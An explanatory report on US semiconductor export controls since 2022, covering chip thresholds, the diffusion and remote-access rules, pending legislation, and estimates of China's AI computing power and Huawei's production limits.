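# Effects of Semiconductor Export Controls on Algorithmic Progress, Energy Demand and AI Competition

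## What do the chip controls restrict, and how have they changed since 2022?

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may have them and for what use. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of AI chips and the machines that make them, mainly to target China. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the leading equipment makers outside the United States, have also restricted exports of the machines. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the American rules. They first covered individual chips and chipmaking tools, then expanded to memory chips, later to chip sales to nearly every country, and by November 2026 to the renting of chips in third countries. The United States also loosened some of these restrictions during that period.

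### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and running the model means multiplying tables of numbers together over and over. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them side by side. Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate the field, started from graphics processors and in 2017 added units built only for this work. Each unit of the first generation did 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick of the chip's clock, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

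A processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly. In a data-centre chip, the data comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double. As that gap widens, fast chips spend more time waiting for data. Slow links between chips also cause delays, because the largest models do not fit on one chip and developers train them on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results.

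How much each property matters depends on the job. Training runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts its parameters after each batch, which requires a great deal of arithmetic and fast links between chips. Inference runs the finished model for users, and its speed is often limited by how fast the chip can read its memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. If one chip runs this model for a single user, it has to read all 70 gigabytes for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. An Nvidia H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so each token takes about 21 milliseconds and the chip cannot exceed 48 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic. When a chip serves many users at once, it does more work with each read of the memory, so arithmetic speed matters more.

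### Who makes the chips, the memory and the machines

Few companies can supply any of this. Nvidia's chips made up 67 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google's 18 per cent and Amazon's 11 per cent, according to *Beyond Chips*, a survey of the controls by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, held a small but growing share. The American firms design their chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

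Chip factories depend on a handful of toolmakers. American Action Forum names five: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. The United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment. Supply is most concentrated in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon. ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, and it has never been free to ship one to China. It also leads in the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which governments still argue over. The controls are practical only because there are so few suppliers and nearly all of them are in the United States or allied countries.

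### How a control works in law

The controls work mainly through licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, each with a technical description, and anyone who wants to send a listed item to certain destinations must apply for a licence. The bureau announces in advance how it will treat applications. It refuses nearly all of them under a "presumption of denial", while an exporter who meets stated conditions has a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review". Much of the policy change since 2022 has consisted of moving products between these two treatments without changing the list.

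Some controls apply to specific buyers. The Entity List names companies and institutions to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. In October 2023 the bureau added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foreign factories then needed an American licence to send these designers the chips made for them.

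The controls reach foreign factories through the foreign direct product rule, which treats a good made abroad as subject to American law if American technology or software went into making it. The Compute Law Blog gives the example of a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American design software for a Chinese customer. The sale needs a licence from the US government, even though neither seller nor buyer is American and the chip never enters the United States. Nearly every advanced factory uses American tools, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip.

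A company on the Entity List can try to avoid its restrictions by setting up a new company under another name. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but six weeks later it suspended the extension until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). For AI chips, an earlier rule already prevented some of this evasion. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance in May 2026 that this requirement still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, but it could rent them, and this gap stayed open until November 2026.

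### Thresholds, and the chips built to fit them

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered both chipmaking equipment and chips. For chips it drew a line through two properties at once. A chip needed a licence for China if its links could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second and its arithmetic reached a score of 4,800. The regulations later named this score total processing performance, or TPP:

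TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers the chip multiplies. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Nvidia's A100 does 156 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 therefore reached both limits, as did its much faster successor, the H100.

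The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a seller could avoid them by changing a chip to fail either one. Nvidia brought out the A800 and the H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the same chips with slower links. The H800 also lost some high-precision arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. The changes made almost no difference to customers who used one chip at a time. The slower links mainly affected training runs across many chips, and engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s.

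The October 2023 rule closed this route by dropping the link test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. To stop sellers from splitting one big chip into several small ones, the bureau added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. A second, lower band began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

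Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 put it just below both of the lower thresholds. It has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic throughput. But the rule did not limit links, or memory inside a finished chip, and Nvidia gave the H20 links as fast as the H100's and faster memory. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the H20 could reach 57 tokens a second, against 48 for the H100. The bureau had set its thresholds with training in mind, and the H20 was very good for inference despite being poor for training.

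| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Free until the October 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | Free until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
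| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 | Licence; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

### Memory, the diffusion rule and the reversals of 2025

In December 2024 the bureau began requiring a licence for HBM sold on its own if it delivered more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package. In practice, this generally exempts the older HBM2 standard but covers HBM2e and later versions, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The rule affects Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which can design processors domestically but have depended on foreign memory for them. HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the processor's own thresholds instead, so the H20 could still be sold in China with a grade of memory that Chinese chipmakers could no longer buy separately.

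The broadest rule was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, which the bureau announced on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, and for the parameters of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It sorted countries into tiers with different levels of access. Most of its requirements were to take effect on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. For the next year and a half it issued no replacement, and the rule stayed on the books while exporters guessed which parts still mattered.

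Between April and August 2025, the government changed its policy on the H20 without changing any threshold. In April it told Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the more powerful H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, put this into effect by moving the H200, its equivalents and less powerful chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the rule, the sale must not take factory capacity away from American customers,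 the buyer must show adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the government could collect its share as a 25 per cent import tariff because the chips must enter the United States for testing.

Del Sozzo and colleagues give a rough measure of these changes. When the H20 was the best chip that could legally be sold to China, the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times its TPP. With the H200, the ratio fell to 3.54, the same as the 2022 thresholds would have produced. Per dollar spent, the ratio fell from 5.2 to 2.6. These ratios compare the peak arithmetic performance of single chips. They don't account for memory, where the H20 was never far behind, or for how many chips buyers could get.

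Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The January rule permitting these sales remains in force.

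### The rule of November 2026

The controls left a large gap because they did not cover renting computing power. In a 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, the bureau had held that providing computing power over a network is not an export, since no controlled item changes hands. The law firm Wiley Rein traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train a model in Malaysia or Thailand on chips it had no right to import. The decision not to enforce the diffusion rule widened the gap, because most chips could then be supplied to data centres in such countries without a licence. Billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

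On 16 November 2026 the bureau filed a 132-page rule on the subject. It took effect three days later as an "interim final" rule, which means it is already binding while the public can comment on it, in this case until 19 January 2027. The timing was partly due to a scandal. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with American export rules.

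The fullest account of the rule's text is Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients. The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. It also restores, for a longer list of countries, the licence requirements that applied before the diffusion rule. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the shipment, so an American cloud company can keep filling a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

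Another part of the controls concerns customers. Anywhere in the world, an exporter needs a licence for any advanced chip it knows will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Significant means a total TPP above 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or some 210 of Nvidia's newer B300s. That is a small installation by current standards; the few thousand H800s that DeepSeek reportedly used would exceed the threshold more than twice over. Data centres networked into one system are counted together, so operators cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later takes on a Chinese customer above the threshold. Systems for online retailers and social media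 companies are exempt, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat.

The bureau regulates chip rental indirectly, by making the licence to export a chip depend on who will rent it, rather than treating rental itself as an export. This gives it little direct control over chips already in place, so the rule threatens their operators with restrictions on future exports. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that ignores the deadline keeps its chips but risks never getting the next generation, so the threat's effectiveness depends on how much the operator wants new American chips. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements "contestable", which suggests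 that lawsuits may follow.

The rule formally ends the diffusion rule, including its control on the parameters of AI models. It still applies the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips worldwide. It also makes it harder for chip factories to show that a chip is not an AI chip when the designer who ordered it lacks American approval. This provision is aimed at designers who order through intermediaries.

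### What Congress may add

The executive branch made all of these rules and can reverse them as quickly as it reversed the H20 ban. Members of both parties want to write some of them into law. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing denounced the step. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over exports of the most advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more of the equipment they sell to China. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January 2026 and would extend the bureau's authority to remote access itself, which the November rule avoided doing.

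*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the package gained its last important backer on 3 December, when Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support. The text of the bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), followed on 8 December, and the House could vote the same week. According to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, for 18 months and order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. He says it also includes a softer version of the MATCH Act that would still stop exports of several critical tools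 China can buy today. The Blackwell ban would change little at first, since the January rule left chips above the H200 under a presumption of denial, but it would prevent the president from allowing Blackwell sales as he did H200 sales.

The defence bill looks likely to pass, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett also said on 29 November that controls would tighten if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

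### What officials said the controls were for

Officials have given different reasons for these rules. In September 2022, three weeks before the first of them, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan argued that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced logic and memory chips. The formal texts gave narrower reasons. The stated purpose of the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to limit China's ability to obtain technology that would modernise its military and so threaten the United States and its allies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the diffusion rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries that accepted security conditions.

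By November 2026 the controls targeted the training of models itself. The new rule is meant to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to a passage quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). By this standard, and by Sullivan's, a strong Chinese model for office work counts as a failure of the controls. By the 2023 standard it counts only if it helps the Chinese armed forces, which is much harder to observe from outside. The press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), also commits the United States to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate business, which every new licence requirement makes a little harder.

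## How much computing power does China have, and how much can it make?

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use about 3 million H100-equivalents of computing power, or roughly 15 per cent of the world's stock. They rented about a third of this from data centres outside China. The total could be wrong by more than a million in either direction, because nobody publishes figures for smuggled or rented chips. Production inside China is easier to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and data centres, expects Huawei to make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production.

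### What the unit leaves out

Analysts convert a mixed stock of chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each type of chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplying by the number of chips of that type. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76.

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed and ignore memory, which matters a great deal for China because its largest legal purchase was the H20. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 1.8 million in memory speed. Totals in H100-equivalents are therefore a fair guide to how much training China can do, but they understate how many users it can serve. They probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do, because those chips have less mature software than Nvidia's and reach less of their rated speed in practice.

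### Four sources of supply

The most complete public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. It covers chips acquired up to about the end of 2025.

Legal imports are the best documented channel, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. ChinaTalk estimates them at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. The H20 makes up nearly half, and the H800 another 116,000. Legal imports in 2026 have been small by comparison. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October were all H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, they added about 80,000 chips.

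American rules explain only part of that low number, because Beijing has also chosen to limit imports since mid-2025. It restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its ban on the chip in July 2025, and TIME cites reports that Chinese customs officials at first blocked the H200 as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

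Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents in diverted chips through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch based this on two calculations. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000, and discounted them for false allegations and chips that never arrived. It then scaled up the result on the guess that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each handles, which gave 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of diversion that is detected, which Epoch thinks could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

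ChinaTalk's estimate for diverted chips is lower than Epoch's, at 452,000. Their counts of physical chips are closer, at 466,000 for Epoch and 378,000 for ChinaTalk. Epoch assumes that more of the chips were recent models, about half of them Blackwells in 2025, and each of those adds more to its total.

Trade records give a partial check on smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). In the largest case in Epoch's database, $2.5 billion of servers held about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, which is plausible for a single route.

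The flow may have grown sharply since. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds at least $11 billion of suspect server trade in 2026, or about 620,000 H100-equivalents at the same ratio. That would be nearly as much as Epoch's median for all the years before. The customs category it uses also includes ordinary servers, but the paper argues that these were AI machines because their average price was $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. It also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is between 1.2 and 2.1 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of H100s and Blackwells, which is well above Epoch's median but partly covers a later period.

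Chips designed in China add about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of that total. Alibaba's chip arm ranks second by number of chips, with 470,000, but its chips are so much weaker that they add only 70,500 H100-equivalents. "Domestic" here refers to who designed the chip. Many of these chips contain foreign silicon and memory, which matters for what China can make in future.

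Remote access is the largest channel and the least certain. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Much of this capacity is in Southeast Asia, and the biggest unknown is the size of a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives far wider bounds of 670,000 and 9 million. The upper bound is the most that could be available after American AI developers take their share of the American cloud, and nobody suggests that China rents that much.

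Network delay seems unlikely to prevent large training runs on rented chips, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre and their distance from the engineers hardly matters. ChinaTalk disagrees, and doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips this way because of the delay. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle.

| Channel, to about the end of 2025 | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Source |
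|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Diverted chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Remote access abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk |

### Why the published totals disagree

The best estimates in the table add up to about 3.05 million. ChinaTalk, which uses a lower figure for diversion, estimates a total of 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese ownership at just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million out of about 20 million.

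The estimates differ almost entirely because they count different chips. Epoch's 5 per cent covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought openly, which total about 1.16 million on ChinaTalk's figures. Chips from the other Chinese designers add 200,000. Adding Epoch's median estimate of diverted chips brings the total physically in China to about 2 million, or 10 per cent of the world's stock. Chips rented abroad account for the remaining million.

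Epoch's newer dataset on chip imports, released in October 2026 and updated in November, supports the middle figure. It uses customs records and domestic production to work out where chips ended up. From these data, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. The dates don't match exactly, so the agreement is partly luck. But customs data can include diverted chips that sales data miss, because an importer may declare a server on arrival in China even if the exporter had no licence to send it there.

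A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much computing power Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. One of the newsletter's readers pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1,590 exaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which is not far below the 2 million physically in China, or about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

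ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report that relays the *South China Morning Post*, also gives a figure of 2.8 million, but as a forecast of remote access alone by the end of 2027, up from about 1 million in 2026. The forecast dates from October 2026, three weeks before the American rule against such rentals, and now looks high.

### One large data centre

Training a leading model takes many chips in one place, so the size of China's largest sites matters as well as the national total. Epoch has studied one closely, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to identify the cooling units on each building, then estimated how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much equipment the buildings could hold. They then matched the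 buildings' opening dates to Huawei's chip sales four months earlier.

They estimate that Horinger is running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. In a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which is about 14 times as much as Horinger and more than all the Chinese-designed chips in ChinaTalk's count combined.

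Horinger is not growing fast either. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a fourth AI building will bring it to 104,000 in December 2026, and that a fifth, with newer Ascend chips, will bring it to 141,000 in early 2028.

### Why Huawei cannot make more chips

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter of the 5.9 million AI chips it expects from Nvidia. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so the expected totals in H100-equivalents are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei had put off selling its AI systems abroad because it could not fill its orders at home.

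The first limit is lithography. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures most of Huawei's processors, has no EUV machines. It prints fine patterns with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, each time with part of the pattern. Each extra pass adds time, expense and a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch expects SMIC to stay about a factor of two behind through 2030, because TSMC is improving too.

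Huawei could make up for sparse transistors with bigger pieces of silicon, but then yield becomes a problem. Yield is the share of dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that work. If defects fall at random, the share without any is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those dies work, D is about 0.0026, and only 12 per cent of dies of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that lithography machines can print, would work. The 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and in the 950, its successor, Huawei went down to two of about 400. At the same defect rate that raises the yield from 18 to 35 per cent. Real yields are probably better than these, since chipmakers can switch off a faulty part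 of a processor and sell the rest. The smaller dies still have a price: a 950 counts as only half an H100, less than the 910C it replaces.

Even so, SMIC could supply many more dies than Huawei is using. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers a month.

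High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. Making it requires stacking thinned memory dies and connecting them vertically through the silicon, with every layer done correctly. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only starting to do this at scale at the beginning of 2026. Until then, Huawei had relied on foreign stock. In the last months of 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each.

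Epoch estimates that if Huawei got 80 per cent of the stockpile, it had 10.4 million memory stacks. A 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight, and about a fifth of stacks are lost in packaging. Including those losses, the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 would have used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in during 2025 would raise that to 430,000, and Epoch expects the stock to run out in 2026.

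| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | Chips | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Only about one chip in six will therefore have Chinese HBM, and half will have no HBM at all. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the user's whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. Slow memory does less harm there than in the second stage, when the model generates its answer one token at a time. Huawei is saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles the second stage.

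These are estimates, and the amounts of smuggled memory are close to guesswork, because Epoch inferred them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But the total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei itself expected, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

### What more Chinese memory would change

Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of this in 2026, falling to 65 per cent in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it, and that XMC, a smaller maker, adds another 10 per cent. It also allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished chip.

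With only this domestic HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. That is around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, up from about half a per cent in 2026 on the same basis. The 4 per cent figure for 2026 is not comparable because it also includes chips with foreign HBM and chips with none. If Huawei continues to smuggle memory or build chips without HBM, its actual share in 2028 will be higher than 1 per cent.

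Huawei gains so little from so much more memory because Nvidia is getting more computing power out of each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9.1 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

By 2028 the weakness of the chips matters almost as much as the lack of memory. The estimate for that year depends heavily on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, whose memory capacity is still undecided and could be between 192 gigabytes and one terabyte. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that Huawei also presented a faster roadmap in September 2026. Huawei does better when measured by memory speed, reaching 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

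Epoch also considered some extreme cases. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as China could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. If China's memory industry reached 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and devoted 30 per cent of them to HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be about four to six times all the computing power available to China at the end of 2025, but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

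Huawei has two ways to get around weak chips. The first is to connect more of them. Its current system links 384 Ascend chips and the next will link up to 8,192, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack, though in a system of 8,192, chips that are far apart have to share slower links. The second is to stack two layers of logic, which Huawei calls LogicFolding. Huawei is trying this first on phone processors, whose small dies make failures more tolerable. In Epoch's example, half of all two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, compared with only about 1 per cent of stacks of the largest dies. The first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031, while Nvidia plans to stack much denser silicon in 2028.

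The growth of China's chip production matters more when Chinese firms can't get computing power from other sources. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington strictly enforces its limits on chip diversion and rental and stops H200 sales to China, the American total in 2030 would be 17 times the Chinese total if China's production grows slowly, and 5 times if it grows fast. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, it would be 5 times with slow growth and 3 times with fast growth.

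### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Jensen Huang and other critics of the controls argue that they push China towards self-reliance, and market-share figures seem to support this argument. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of openly sold AI computing power in China. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing by the data company WireScreen, says that 41 per cent of the AI-server chips shipped in China that year were domestic. WireScreen includes smuggled chips and Epoch does not, which helps explain why foreign chips still have a majority in WireScreen's figures.

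Chinese chipmakers can gain market share at home without making more chips. Suppose Chinese companies buy 40 domestic chips and 60 foreign ones, and a new control halves the imports. The domestic share rises from 40 to 57 per cent, but the country gets 30 per cent fewer chips. Something like this happened in 2025, when Huawei overtook Nvidia, which Epoch attributes to the pause in H20 exports.

Total output is a better test. Huawei's grew a lot, and the number of chips it makes is set to almost double in 2026, but the world market grew faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold worldwide each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Huawei's growth also relied partly on foreign components. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another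 company.

China's effort to make its own chips also began well before October 2022. The state set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. CXMT was founded in 2016. Huawei launched its first Ascend chips and the software for them in 2018, the year before the United States put it on the Entity List, and SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre chips before the 2022 rules. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also dates the domestic effort to years before the AI boom. Given China's industrial policy and worldwide demand for AI chips, much of the growth since 2022 would probably have happened without the controls.

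The best evidence that the controls sped up China's chipmaking is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China had little reason to rush to build its own HBM industry while it could buy from Samsung. About two years after China lost that supply, CXMT is on course to raise its HBM capacity sixfold in a single year. The controls are not the only possible cause, though, because HBM became so profitable that a large memory maker would have wanted to enter the market anyway.

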